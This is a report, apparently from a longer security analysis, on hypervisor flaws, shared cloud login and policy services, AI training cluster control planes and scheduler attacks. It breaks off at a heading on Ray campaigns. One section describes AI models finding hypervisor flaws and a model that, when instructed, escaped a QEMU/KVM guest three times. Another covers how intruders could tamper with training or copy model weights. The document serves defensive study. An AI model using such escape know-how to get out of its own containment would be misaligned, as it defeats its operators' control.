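On 24 November 2026 Broadcom fixed another 23 flaws in VMware products, with severity scores from 3.4 to 9.8 (*VMSA-2026-0011*, 2026). Four were critical. An attacker can reach at least three of those over the network without logging in, according to *VMware fixes 23 vulnerabilities in its products* by CESNET, the Czech academic network. One bypasses the login on vCenter. The other two are in a service on ESX, as Broadcom now calls ESXi, and like an escape they let an attacker run code on the host. None of the three is an escape in the usual sense, because the attacker doesn't need to control a guest first.

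The table compares them with the three flaws of March 2025.

| Flaw | What the attacker needs first | What the attacker gains | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-22226 | Administrator rights in a guest | Contents of the VMX process's memory | 7.1 |
| CVE-2025-22224 | Administrator rights in a guest | Control of the VMX process | 9.3 |
| CVE-2025-22225 | Control of the VMX process | Control of the host | 8.2 |
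| CVE-2026-123903 | Network connection to vCenter | Access to vCenter | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-123910 and CVE-2026-123911 | Network connection to the host | Control of the host | 9.8 |

Isolating the management network prevents anyone outside it from exploiting the flaws in the last two rows. It doesn't protect against the first three, because a guest must be able to send requests to its own emulated devices. If an operator lets guests connect to the management network, a guest could also use the last two flaws against its own host and every other host it can reach.

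CESNET listed a temporary workaround for the two critical host flaws on ESX 8.0, but fixes for two other flaws in ESX 9.0 were still pending the day after the advisory came out.

### Hypervisor flaws found with AI

Finding an escape used to take scarce specialists a long time, but during 2026 AI models began to do much of that work. Anthropic gave one model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners for defensive work. The security company SOCRadar notes that Anthropic's published findings from the model include a flaw in a virtual machine monitor (hypervisor). A reported flaw is weaker evidence than a working escape, but others soon produced escapes that worked.

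In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) describes asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a QEMU and KVM guest. It escaped three times, first through recently disclosed flaws, then through disclosed flaws that remained in the fully updated system, and finally through flaws nobody had reported. Installing updates promptly would have prevented only the first escape. Dinaburg, who works at the security firm Trail of Bits, tested one machine and told the model to escape, so the result shows what the model can do but not how often it would try unprompted. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes* (2026) adds that Firecracker, a smaller alternative to QEMU, provided some containment but still had vulnerabilities.

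Firecracker imitates fewer devices, which leaves fewer places for an error, but it still depends on the Linux kernel. In August 2026 the cloud company Vercel, which runs customers' code in Firecracker guests, offered prizes from a $1 million pool to anyone who could break the guests' isolation. In *PwnEscape*, Yibelo reports finding a flaw within three days with an automated research system and later developing it into a full escape to the host. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that Vercel's chief executive confirmed the finding on 3 October as a flaw in KVM, but Yibelo's later account places it in Linux's networking code. Operators who had chosen a small hypervisor and configured it well were still exposed. Vercel warned other affected providers and worked with Yibelo to coordinate the fixes.

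The Hacker News' *AI-Found Linux Kernel Flaw Gives Local Users Root* (2026) describes another kernel flaw, Vghost, which in specific configurations lets a guest take over the QEMU process on its host. Nasr's public bug report, *VM guest escape via 9p filesystem exploit*, describes an escape found with a language-model tool. It affects guests that share a folder with the host, and gives the attacker whatever access QEMU has on the host. Nasr also asked QEMU's maintainers how they wanted to handle about a hundred more unverified bugs that the tool had found. Most are probably minor, but any escapes among them stay open while the bugs wait to be checked.

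### How often intruders need an escape

In the published intrusions, attackers more often reached the control layer by means other than an escape. UNC3944 used reset passwords, and Armory Castle used a login bypass in vCenter. CrowdStrike's *Hypervisor Jackpotting* recounts that the ESXiArgs ransomware campaign of February 2023 targeted hosts that exposed a vulnerable service to the internet. Even the intruder Huntress caught with an escape toolkit had started with a VPN and a stolen account.

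The difference in effort probably explains much of this. The escape toolkit needed separate data for each of the 155 builds it supported, whereas a stolen administrator's password works on any version of the software. An attacker who can get that password by phoning a help desk has little reason to use a zero-day exploit.

However, the published cases probably undercount escapes. Security software inside a guest can't inspect the host, and neither AWS nor Google noticed L1TF Reloaded while it ran on their machines. A victim who finds a stolen password in the logs may also stop looking for anything more elaborate.

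The balance also depends on who uses the guests. In a private data centre, getting the administrator rights that the March 2025 flaws require is a real obstacle, and an intruder who has them often has passwords to try as well. A tenant in a public cloud has those rights from the start but usually has no account on the provider's management server, so an escape may be the most direct route to the host. A provider that runs strangers' code on shared machines therefore has more reason than a company that runs only its own code to worry about escapes that AI can find with little effort.

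## Shared cloud services whose failure reached every customer

A cloud provider with flawless hypervisors would still run services that all its customers share. One checks users' identities, and another accepts or rejects requests to start a machine or open a file. These services have authority over customers in every data centre, so a single failure can spread worldwide. None of the following three failures involved an escape from a virtual machine. In 2023 a Chinese espionage group used one stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations. In 2025 a researcher found a way into almost any customer's directory at Microsoft, and a faulty database record disrupted much of Google Cloud for about three hours.

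### Microsoft's 2016 signing key

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government. In May and June 2023 the group forged login tokens for Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, using a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The group broke into email at 22 organisations and into 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

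The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. Microsoft has a separate login system, with its own keys, for companies and governments. Some customers wanted to look up both sets of keys in one place, so Microsoft published a common list. It did not properly update its token-checking software to tell the two sets apart, so Exchange Online accepted tokens signed with a consumer key for work accounts. With the key and this flaw, the group could open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world, a far wider reach than Armory Castle gained with one company's vCenter key.

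Applications other than email that relied on Microsoft's login would also have accepted the forged tokens if they supported consumer accounts or made the same checking error. Microsoft was confident that the group had used the key only on Exchange Online, and believed the group had chosen few targets to avoid detection. The number of organisations affected, 22, was therefore limited more by the group's restraint than by what the key could access.

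Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. Its business login system replaced keys automatically, but staff replaced the consumer keys by hand. They stopped in 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. This avoided the risk of another outage but left old keys valid, and Microsoft had no alarm to flag ageing keys. The key was seven years old when the group used it.

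The State Department's security team saw unusual access to its mail on 15 June 2023. The next day it received several alerts from "Big Yellow Taxi", a rule it had written to detect such access. The rule had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft. The rule depended on a detailed mailbox log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, which few if any of the other victims had.

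The earliest known access was on 15 May, a month before the State Department noticed. The intrusion may have started earlier, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or compromised devices, and took until 26 June to work out that someone was forging tokens. After Microsoft revoked the key, none of its own systems signed anything with it, so any further use had to come from the intruders, which helped investigators find the other victims.

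The Commerce Department had a harder time investigating. Microsoft turned on detailed logging for it after the intrusion but could not supply earlier records because it had never collected them. Microsoft first told the department that the group had taken its data on 21 June, but records later showed access from 6 June.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It criticised Microsoft for a series of avoidable errors, for relying on a customer to discover the theft, and for lacking controls that other cloud providers had. Microsoft had also let an engineer from a newly acquired company connect a compromised laptop to its network, and Storm-0558 used that laptop to get in during 2021. The Board also cited a separate intrusion by a Russian group and said that a company as central as Microsoft owes its customers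 a high standard of security.

The remaining criticism was that Microsoft was slow to correct a public statement. In September 2023 the company said the group had probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had found no dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. By then it had investigated 46 hypotheses and still did not know how or when the group got the key. Until a provider knows how a key was stolen, it cannot be sure that its customers are protected from another theft by the same route.

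Other large providers had designed their login systems to limit this kind of damage. Google recorded tokens in a database where possible, so that it could reject any token it had not issued. Such a check does not work for outside companies' services that rely on the provider's login. AWS derived signing keys that each authorised only a specific action, and Oracle gave each customer a separate pair of keys.

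According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), the company has since moved its keys into dedicated hardware and begun replacing them automatically. It has also moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which encrypt their memory so that the host's software cannot read it. Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new* reports that about 95% of business signing machines have made the same move. These measures make keys harder to steal and shorten the useful life of a stolen key, but they do not reduce the number of customers who depend on each key.

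### An internal token that worked for any customer

In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way to get similar access without stealing a key. The flaw, CVE-2025-55241, was in Entra ID, Microsoft's login and directory service for organisations. Each customer has its own directory of users, which Microsoft calls a tenant. Mollema explains in *One Token to rule them all* that a token from a test directory could also open other customers' directories.

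Microsoft's services sometimes need to act on a user's behalf, such as when Exchange looks something up in the directory for the person using it. Microsoft had an undocumented "Actor token" for this. Microsoft signed the token, but the service using it added the user's name in an unsigned outer layer. Anyone who held an Actor token could therefore impersonate any user in the customer's directory for 24 hours, and nobody could revoke the token during that time. The token also bypassed the customer's login restrictions, and Microsoft kept no log of issuing it.

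This design was risky even inside one organisation, and a second error extended the risk to every customer. Azure AD Graph, an old interface to the directory, checked that the Actor token was genuine but not that it belonged to the customer whose directory it was being used to open. Storm-0558 had benefited from a similar mistake, in which software verified a signature but did not check what the key was for.

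An attacker could have impersonated a global administrator, who has full control of an organisation's directory and can take control of anything the organisation rents in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The attacker could then have managed the organisation's virtual machines as if they owned them, even if the hypervisors had kept every machine perfectly separate. Mollema thought an attacker could have taken only minutes to gather the information needed to compromise most tenants, but he tested the individual steps only in test tenants.

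Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July. On 6 August Microsoft blocked the use of customers' credentials to obtain Actor tokens for the old interface. It published the CVE on 4 September, and Mollema published an account of the flaw on 17 September. Biometric Update's *Microsoft patch of widespread Entra ID authentication flaw disclosed* reports that the severity score later rose from 9.0 to the maximum of 10.

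Customers could not have blocked the attack by changing a setting, but central control helped because they did not have to install the fix themselves. Many owners of VMware hosts, by contrast, were slow to patch the escape flaws of March 2025.

Microsoft said its internal telemetry showed no abuse of the flaw. Customers can do little to check this, because reading their directories through the old interface left no trace in their logs. Changes usually did leave an entry, which showed an administrator's username next to the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange, and Mollema published a search for that mismatch. Microsoft may have better records than its customers, as it did in 2023, but it has not given outsiders enough detail to judge how much abuse it could detect from them.

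Practical 365's *Death by Token* criticises Microsoft for missing the flaw throughout its Secure Future Initiative, a security programme it announced in November 2023. Serious flaws in the shared login service have continued to appear. In August 2026 Microsoft (2026) disclosed one that also scored 10 and could have let an attacker run code on Entra ID over the network without logging in. Microsoft had already fixed it, and a day later corrected the advisory to state that nobody had exploited it.

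### Google's faulty policy record

The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025 involved no attacker. It began in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's application programming interfaces (APIs) is authorised and within the customer's usage quota. Other software uses these APIs to send instructions to the cloud. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) reproduces Google's full report on the outage.

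Google runs Service Control separately in each region (a group of data centres in one area), with a policy database for each. This should keep a failure within one region, but quotas apply worldwide, so the databases copied policy changes to each other within seconds.

| Time (US Pacific) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 May | Google adds new quota-checking code, which it distributes region by region |
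| 12 June, about 10:45 | A policy record with blank fields enters the database and spreads worldwide; Service Control starts crashing |
| Within 2 minutes | Engineers begin investigating |
| Within 10 minutes | They find the cause |
| After about 25 minutes | They have a switch ready to turn off the faulty check |
| Within 40 minutes | The switch has reached every region, and smaller regions start to recover |
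| 12:48 | All regions except us-central1 have recovered |
| 13:49 | The main incident ends |
| 18:18 | Google's Vertex AI prediction service fully recovers |

The new code could not handle a blank field. Google's gradual rollout never tested the faulty part, because that part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none did until 12 June. Google had also left out a feature flag, a setting that would have let it turn on the new check for a few projects at a time. Its engineers believe the flag would have exposed the error before customers saw it.

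Recovery caused a second problem in us-central1, one of the largest regions, where many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all needed. Google had not programmed them to wait for random, increasing intervals before trying again. Engineers had to limit the restarts and send some of the traffic to other databases.

The failure affected more than 70 Google Cloud products, as well as Gmail and other office services. Google (2025) reported that virtual machines already running continued to work, but customers had intermittent trouble using the APIs and web pages that control them. This still affected companies whose own products needed those APIs. Snowflake (2025), which sells data storage and analysis, reported that customers in several regions might have been unable to use its services for almost three hours, and attributed this to a fault at an infrastructure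 provider.

Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because the outage had also disabled its status page. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud as well, so they lost the tools that should have warned them.

After the outage, Google froze changes to Service Control and listed further remedies, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) also reproduces. Google planned to copy global data in stages, with time to detect errors, and to put all changes to critical programs behind feature flags that are off by default. It also promised better testing, random delays between restart attempts, and monitoring and status pages that keep working during a cloud outage.

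Another remedy was to divide Service Control into separate parts that "fail open", so requests can continue if one check breaks. This is reasonable for quotas, where the likely result is that some customers briefly exceed their limits, but it would be dangerous for authorisation, where a broken check would let unauthorised requests through. Separating the two would let Google keep refusing those requests while it repairs the quota check.

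### How the harms differed

| | Storm-0558 | CVE-2025-55241 | Google Cloud outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets read | Email from 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | Possible in almost any tenant; Microsoft detected no abuse | None reported |
| Data altered | None reported | Possible, with an administrator's rights | None reported |
| Service stopped | No | Possible, with an administrator's rights | API requests failed worldwide |
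| Who noticed first | A customer, after at least a month | An outside researcher | Google's engineers, within two minutes |

The outage was the most visible of the three failures and the easiest to undo. Google could restore the service by turning off one check, but Microsoft could not recover the emails that Storm-0558 had copied. The Entra ID flaw could have caused all three harms but is not known to have caused any.

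How quickly a problem was detected also depended on the kind of harm. A service that rejects its customers' requests sets off alarms almost immediately, but a forged token takes longer to detect because it produces a successful login.

### Staged rollout and regional isolation

The failures involving Microsoft's consumer key, its Actor tokens and Google's policy data each affected customers around the world, with few internal boundaries to stop an error. The Google outage became worldwide because the data was replicated instantly, without a gradual rollout. Poor logging was mainly a problem in the two Microsoft cases, where it hampered the response.

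In a staged rollout, a provider makes a change in one small area, watches for problems, and then extends it. Google did this for its code but not for the data that the code read. Its engineers found the cause within ten minutes, so a half-hour pause after the first region might have kept the damage there. This is somewhat optimistic, because a crash in one small region may attract less attention than one everywhere. Staging also means that regions may briefly apply different quotas, which Google has said it will accept.

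Security fixes are harder to stage. A provider that discovers a stolen signing key needs to revoke it everywhere at once, or the intruder can keep using it in regions that still accept it. This requires a fast route for emergencies, but a mistake sent through that route could cause another worldwide outage. The provider can reduce this risk by using the fast route only to revoke keys and turn features off, and sending new code and data through the slower process.

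Replacing keys regularly would make a worldwide key change less of an emergency. The Cyber Safety Review Board suggests replacing keys automatically, as often as monthly, and monitoring the process. Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer keys because doing it by hand seemed too risky. A provider that replaces keys every month is more likely to find faults in the procedure before it needs to revoke a stolen key in a hurry. Frequent replacement would not keep out an intruder who can steal each new key too, so it also matters that the theft of the 2016 key remains unexplained.

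Regional isolation is meant to let each region keep working, and keep its own secrets, when another fails. Microsoft runs its national clouds separately from its public cloud, with their own token-signing keys. Mollema thinks the separate keys would probably have stopped an attacker in the public cloud from reaching the national clouds through the Entra ID flaw, but could not test this. The national clouds may still have had the same flaw internally, because separate keys do not fix faulty software.

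Two later Google failures stayed within one area. Google Cloud (2026) describes one of them, a power and cooling failure in the Netherlands in July 2026 that disrupted services for almost 15 hours. It affected 24 private clouds belonging to 20 customers of Google's VMware service, along with some bare-metal and storage customers. A power failure is naturally local, so this is weak evidence that Google's software is well isolated.

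An outage on 20 August 2026 is a better comparison because it affected many of the same core services as the 2025 outage, including access management. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the disruption lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes in the us-west1 region. It affected running services as well as the systems that control them, so it may have been worse for customers there than the June 2025 outage. A company with working copies in other regions could switch to them.

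When keys are isolated only by region, one stolen key still exposes every customer in that region. The Cyber Safety Review Board therefore also recommends tying keys to individual customers. This creates more keys to store, replace and monitor, but it firmly limits what a thief can do with any one of them.

The Board recommends that providers log all access to signing keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires. With such logs, Microsoft might have been able to trace the theft of the 2016 key. The Board also recommends that providers give customers logs of all access to their business data, including the provider's own access, at no extra charge, and keep those logs for at least six months. The Commerce Department could then have investigated the intrusion it suffered from the first day.

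## How a large AI training cluster is controlled

The failures at Microsoft and Google spread through services that all their customers shared. A company that trains a large AI model often has a cluster of servers to itself, so it faces less risk from other customers. But the cluster still needs software that can start, stop and monitor work on every server at once. Training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. A server often holds eight of them, and a large training job can run across more than a thousand servers for months.

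### Kubernetes and Slurm

Many of these clusters use Kubernetes, Slurm or both. Kubernetes is an orchestrator, software that starts, places, restarts and connects workloads across many servers. It runs them in containers, which it places in groups called pods. Containers are lighter than virtual machines because they share their server's operating system.

The Kubernetes documentation describes a control plane with a few central parts. Users, administrators and other programs send requests to the API server, which checks that they have permission. A database called etcd holds the cluster's records. The scheduler chooses a server for each new pod, and programs called controllers keep the cluster in the state that users asked for. On every server, an agent called the kubelet makes sure the pods are running.

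The API server and etcd together do much the same job as vCenter. According to Kubernetes' *Securing a Cluster*, write access to etcd amounts to full administrative rights over the cluster (cluster-admin). Read access is nearly as dangerous, because etcd holds the cluster's passwords and keys unless the operator stores them elsewhere, and encrypting them in etcd is optional. Some security products request permission to read every secret in the cluster, which in effect gives them cluster-admin rights too.

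Ordinary users may also have wider access than their administrators realise. Kubernetes divides a cluster into namespaces, which operators can use to separate teams or projects. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, a user allowed to start workloads in a namespace can also reach its secrets and storage, and can act with the rights of any program account there. Teams that do not trust each other therefore need separate namespaces.

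Slurm is a scheduler, software that assigns queued jobs to servers and GPUs. It manages jobs on more than 65% of the supercomputers in the TOP500 ranking, according to NVIDIA's *Running Large-Scale GPU Workloads on Kubernetes with Slurm*. The *Overview* by SchedMD, which develops Slurm, describes a central controller and a small program, or daemon, on each server. SchedMD compares the daemon to a remote shell because it waits for work, runs it, reports back and waits for more. An optional accounting database records each user's resource use and can serve several clusters.

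Slurm's controller also signs a credential for each part of a job, authorising the job to run on particular servers. Someone who could forge that signature might be able to run work without the controller's approval. The danger is similar to that of a stolen vCenter key, though it should be limited to the clusters that trust the signature.

| Function | VMware data centre | Kubernetes | Slurm |
|---|---|---|---|
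| Accepts administrators' commands | vCenter | API server | Controller |
| Stores the system's records | vCenter's databases | etcd | Controller's saved state and accounting database |
| Carries out commands on each server | ESXi | Kubelet | Node daemon |
| Keeps workloads on one server apart | ESXi | The server's operating system | The server's operating system |

The analogy with virtualisation works well for the first three rows. An intruder with full control of the API server or the Slurm controller can direct work on every server beneath it, as an intruder in vCenter can. The analogy fits the last row less well because ESXi is a separate layer underneath its guests, whereas containers run on the same operating system as the kubelet or Slurm's daemon.

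### Slurm inside Kubernetes

Researchers tend to know Slurm, while the teams that run data centres often prefer Kubernetes. Slinky, an open-source project from SchedMD (now owned by NVIDIA), lets them use both. One of its programs runs a complete Slurm cluster inside Kubernetes, with each Slurm component in its own pod. NVIDIA uses it on clusters with more than 1,000 GPU servers and 8,000 GPUs, and found that GPUs communicated as fast as they did under Slurm alone.

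Kubernetes starts the Slurm controller, restarts it after a crash, and supplies its configuration and secrets. The two systems also share information about the servers, so when an administrator takes a server out of service in Kubernetes, Slurm stops sending it jobs. This saves work, but a faulty health check in Kubernetes could withdraw healthy servers from Slurm.

A Kubernetes cluster-admin can therefore read Slurm's secrets, change its configuration or stop it, regardless of the permissions set in Slurm. A Slurm administrator does not automatically have the same power over Kubernetes. An operator who combines the two should treat Kubernetes as the more powerful system, even if researchers never use it directly.

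Renting a cluster adds the provider's own control plane. *Slurm on Crusoe Managed Kubernetes* (O'Connor, 2026) explains how Crusoe, which rents out GPUs, built its service on Slinky. Crusoe runs its management software separately from customers' workloads, and customers can change only the settings it exposes. This makes it harder for a customer to interfere with the provider, but it does less to protect customers if someone compromises the provider, because the same software manages their otherwise separate clusters.

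### One job from submission to checkpoint

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes how the team trained six language models under Slurm. The largest model has about 375 billion parameters.

A researcher prepares the training program on a login server and submits it to Slurm from there. The K2 Team uses its own submission tool, which can launch a job, stop it cleanly or restart it from the last valid checkpoint. Whoever controls the login server can see the researcher's scripts and use the researcher's access to submit or cancel jobs. At Crusoe, researchers have administrator rights on their login servers and a shared home folder that is also available on the servers that run the jobs.

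Slurm's controller then places the job in a queue. The K2 Team shares its servers with other workloads, so the job's account and service level determine its priority and whether it can displace another job. A controller administrator can delay or cancel the job. Someone who altered the accounting database might change which team gets the GPUs but could not read the model there, because the database holds only usage records and limits.

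Some teams use other software for this step. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Kueue manages quotas and priorities on Kubernetes, and Ray, a framework that attackers have also targeted, starts each run and connects its parts.

When enough servers are free, the controller assigns them to the job, and the daemon on each one starts the training program. Under Slinky, the daemon runs in a pod started by the kubelet. An intruder who controls a server's operating system while the job runs can read the job's files and memory, change its program or stop it. According to the Kubernetes documentation, direct access to a kubelet can let someone run commands in every pod on its server without leaving an entry in the audit log. Defenders therefore also need records from the server and the network.

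During training, the GPUs repeatedly calculate small corrections to the weights and combine them. Every 30 minutes, the K2 Team's monitor checks the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors. If the loss stays above a set level for ten steps and rises by enough over those steps, the monitor restarts the job from an earlier checkpoint. Pre-training, the stage that uses most of the computing power, involved 40 rollbacks of more than 250 steps for the largest model, from all causes. The monitor can discard hours of work without human approval, but it checks only the loss, so it would not detect tampering that left the loss looking normal.

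About every 250 steps, the GPUs write their parts of a checkpoint to shared storage in parallel. A scheduled program later copies completed checkpoints to Amazon's S3 storage service. The largest model's finished weights are 758 GB, and a checkpoint is bigger because it includes other data needed to resume training. Anyone who can read that storage can copy the model, and anyone who can write to it could damage the model or replace it with an altered version.

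The K2 Team publishes its checkpoints, so it loses little if someone copies one. For a company that sells access to a model but keeps the weights private, the checkpoint folder may be the most valuable thing in the cluster. The Slurm controller can start a job under an account that can read those files, even though it doesn't handle them directly.

### Meta, ByteDance and the growth of single jobs

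*MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheduler of the same name that Meta built for itself. It handled tens of thousands of training workloads a day across tens of regions, using roughly 100,000 GPUs. Before MAST, users chose which region to run in, and GPU demand from high-priority jobs in the busiest region was 2.63 times the supply. MAST reduced that ratio to 0.98.

MAST has three levels. A global scheduler ranks the waiting jobs, regional schedulers compete to offer the best placement, and cluster managers start the containers. A companion program copies training data between regions in advance, moving hundreds of petabytes a day. MAST interrupted each workload once on average to make room for others, normally saving a checkpoint first. The scheduler could therefore stop almost any training job at Meta as part of its normal work. Even the largest regional scheduler,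 one level down, managed 20,000 GPUs and 64,000 other machines.

Every level has a standby that takes over if the main copy crashes. The standby rebuilds its records from a shared, replicated database and from the level below. This protects against a broken server, but if an intruder or a faulty program corrupted the database, the standby might load the same bad records.

MAST also scheduled the training of Llama 3, Meta's language model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the job used up to 16,000 of the 24,000 GPUs in a cluster housed in one building, and saved its checkpoints to Tectonic, Meta's general-purpose file system. In *ScaleAcross Explorer* (2026), Li, Golden and colleagues report that training for Llama 4 used more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. They expect the next generation to need millions of GPUs, possibly in regions more than 200 kilometres apart.

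This growth weakens the regional boundary that once limited failures. Choudhury and colleagues kept each workload within one region because spreading it across several would have made it too slow. If a job spans several regions, a failure in one can interrupt the work in all the others.

ByteDance gives its control software power over the training program as well as the servers. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, whose controller runs outside the training job and sends commands to an agent in every pod. The controller can stop training, remove a suspect server, bring in a spare and restart from a checkpoint. It can also install new training code or restore an older version without rebuilding the pods. Changing the code this way took 65 seconds on 16,384 GPUs, compared with almost 13 minutes when the job was put back in the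 queue. In a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, ByteRobust achieved up to 97% productive time.

Someone who took over such a controller could change what a model learns while the job appeared to run normally. ByteRobust records code changes in a database, which would help investigators if the intruder could not edit it. Restarts alone would be weak evidence of an intrusion, because faults and deliberate changes also cause them. One ByteDance job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days for these reasons.

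### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

On 11 December 2024, a faulty change to OpenAI's Kubernetes clusters, not an attack, disrupted ChatGPT, the company's API and its video generator, Sora, for more than four hours. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, engineers found the cause almost immediately but could not reach the systems they needed in order to fix it.

OpenAI operated hundreds of Kubernetes clusters and wanted to monitor their control planes more closely. Engineers tested a new monitoring service on a staging cluster on 10 December and found no problems. They started the release at 2:23 p.m. Pacific time the next day, and it reached all the clusters between 2:51 and 3:20.

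The service made every server in a cluster send demanding requests to the API servers, and each request took more work to process in a larger cluster. The total load therefore grew roughly with the square of the number of servers, so a cluster ten times the size of the test cluster would produce about a hundred times the load. The engineers had checked how much processor time and memory the new service would use, but not how much load it would put on the API servers.

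Programs that were already running should have survived the loss of the control plane. But they found each other through DNS, which translates names into network addresses, and in OpenAI's clusters DNS depended on the API servers. Each server kept temporary copies of recent addresses, which hid the fault for up to 20 minutes while the release continued. When those copies expired, the servers all requested new addresses and added to the load.

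Alerts went off at 3:13, and engineers identified the cause at 3:16, just as customers began to notice. They had to remove the monitoring service, but they could do that only through the API servers it had overloaded. The first cluster did not recover until 4:36, 80 minutes after they found the cause.

The engineers simultaneously shrank the clusters to reduce the number of requests, blocked network access to the administrative interfaces, and gave the API servers more capacity. They eventually regained enough control to delete the service, and moved traffic to healthy clusters where they could. Some clusters then struggled because many programs tried at the same time to download what they needed, much as Google's restarting programs overloaded their database six months later. ChatGPT recovered fully at 7:01 and the API at 7:38.

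VMware administrators face a similar problem when they need vCenter to repair the systems that vCenter depends on. Dividing the system into hundreds of clusters also did little to contain the mistake behind OpenAI's outage, because one release process changed them all in half an hour.

OpenAI announced five remedies:

- Release infrastructure changes in stages, and monitor the control plane as well as the services that customers use.
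- Test deliberately what happens when the control plane fails or a bad change goes out.
- Build an emergency route to the API servers that works even when they are overloaded.
- Stop important services from depending on the control plane to find each other.
- Make clusters start faster, and practise replacing a whole one.

The emergency route needs especially careful protection, since it would give an intruder the same access as the engineers.

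In an outage like OpenAI's, a training job might have kept running after ChatGPT went down. Crusoe's Slurm controller runs as a single pod, which Kubernetes usually restarts within two minutes if it fails, and O'Connor notes that running jobs continue in the meantime. But if one of the job's servers breaks while the control software is down, the software can't replace that server. Wan and colleagues cite Meta's average of one hardware failure every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs. If failures occur at random at that rate, a job of that size has about a 79% chance of at least one failure during an outage as long as OpenAI's. With 1,024 GPUs, for which O'Connor gives an average of about eight hours between interruptions, the chance is about 42%.

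### How training clusters differ from virtualised clouds

Giving each tenant a separate cluster, as Crusoe does for its customers, limits the damage from a break-in, because an intruder in one cluster does not directly gain access to another customer's data. It does less to protect the customer whose cluster is breached, since that cluster may contain all its training work. A single tenant can also include many teams. Meta's scheduler gives each team a GPU quota, which limits how much computing the team can use but does not keep its files secret from other teams.

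Running on bare metal removes the risk that an intruder will escape through a hypervisor flaw, but it also removes a layer of protection. According to the Kubernetes project, a user who can run privileged containers, which have extra rights over the server, can use them to take control of it. A customer with administrator rights inside a virtual machine would still have to get past the hypervisor. Without a hypervisor, defenders also cannot use one to monitor a compromised operating system. A DPU can still restrict the server's network traffic, but it cannot replace the hypervisor's view of what is running inside.

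When thousands of GPUs run a single job, one failure can disrupt much more work. In ByteDance's 9,600-GPU job, an eight-GPU server made up less than 0.1% of the hardware, but its failure could stall the entire job. In a virtualised cloud, most virtual machines on other hosts keep running when one host fails. Spare servers and frequent checkpoints make a training stoppage much shorter, provided that the control software still works.

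Altered results can spread in the same way. Wan and colleagues warn that one server's faulty correction can contaminate the weights for the whole job, because all the servers combine their results. They were discussing hardware faults, but a deliberate error could spread through the same calculation. Such hardware faults are hard to find even when nobody is hiding them, and NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of them at ByteDance.

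How well splitting a model among thousands of GPUs protects it from theft depends on how the developer divides the work. In the K2 Team's largest job, each GPU stored only a small part of the model. But each server collected the layers it needed for its calculations one after another, so the whole model passed through every server during each training step. Meta assigns different layers to different groups of servers, so an intruder on one server would see only some of the layers.

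Shared storage widens the blast radius most for secrecy, because it holds a complete copy of the model. It narrows the blast radius of outages, because a saved checkpoint limits how much work a failure can destroy. DeepSeek's cluster, described in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), saved a checkpoint about every five minutes, so a hardware failure destroyed only the last few minutes of training. ByteRobust can save one at every training step and keep backup pieces in the memory of other servers. Each extra copy helps with recovery but gives the operator another place to protect. Copies are also of little use against an intruder who can reach all of them, as CloudNordic's customers learned.

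Researchers' broad access also increases the damage an attacker can do. Researchers need to install software, change training code and open checkpoints, often several times a day. At Crusoe they can do this from login servers that share a home folder with the rest of the cluster. If a researcher can read a model's checkpoints, someone who steals that researcher's account can copy them without compromising Kubernetes or Slurm. Separate storage permissions for each project would limit the theft to the models the researcher works on.

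## Attacks on job schedulers: Ray and Slurm

A scheduler exists to run code that people send it, so its security depends on who can send it work. Until late 2025 Ray had no login of its own, so operators had to keep strangers off the network. Slurm checks which user sent each request, using a secret key that the cluster's servers share. Attackers have been taking over exposed Ray clusters since 2023, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. In 2020, intruders using logins stolen from researchers forced several European supercomputing centres offline.

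### Ray's reliance on a private network

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads a Python program across many servers. The company Anyscale maintains it, and AI developers use it to train models, adjust them and serve them to customers.

A Ray cluster has a web dashboard and a service that accepts jobs. According to the *Security* page of Ray's documentation, anyone who can reach these services over the network can run any code on the cluster. Operators are therefore supposed to put the cluster on an isolated network and run only code they trust. Ray does not separate the jobs within a cluster or limit what each developer may do there, so teams that need protection from each other need separate clusters.

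Kubernetes, by contrast, checks each user's permissions before it accepts a request. Many operators run Ray, which has few such checks, inside Kubernetes. This is safe only if Ray has few permissions in Kubernetes. The security company Oligo Security found an exposed cluster where the program that manages Ray on Kubernetes had administrator permissions. An intruder there might have been able to move from one team's jobs to the whole Kubernetes cluster.

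### The ShadowRay campaigns

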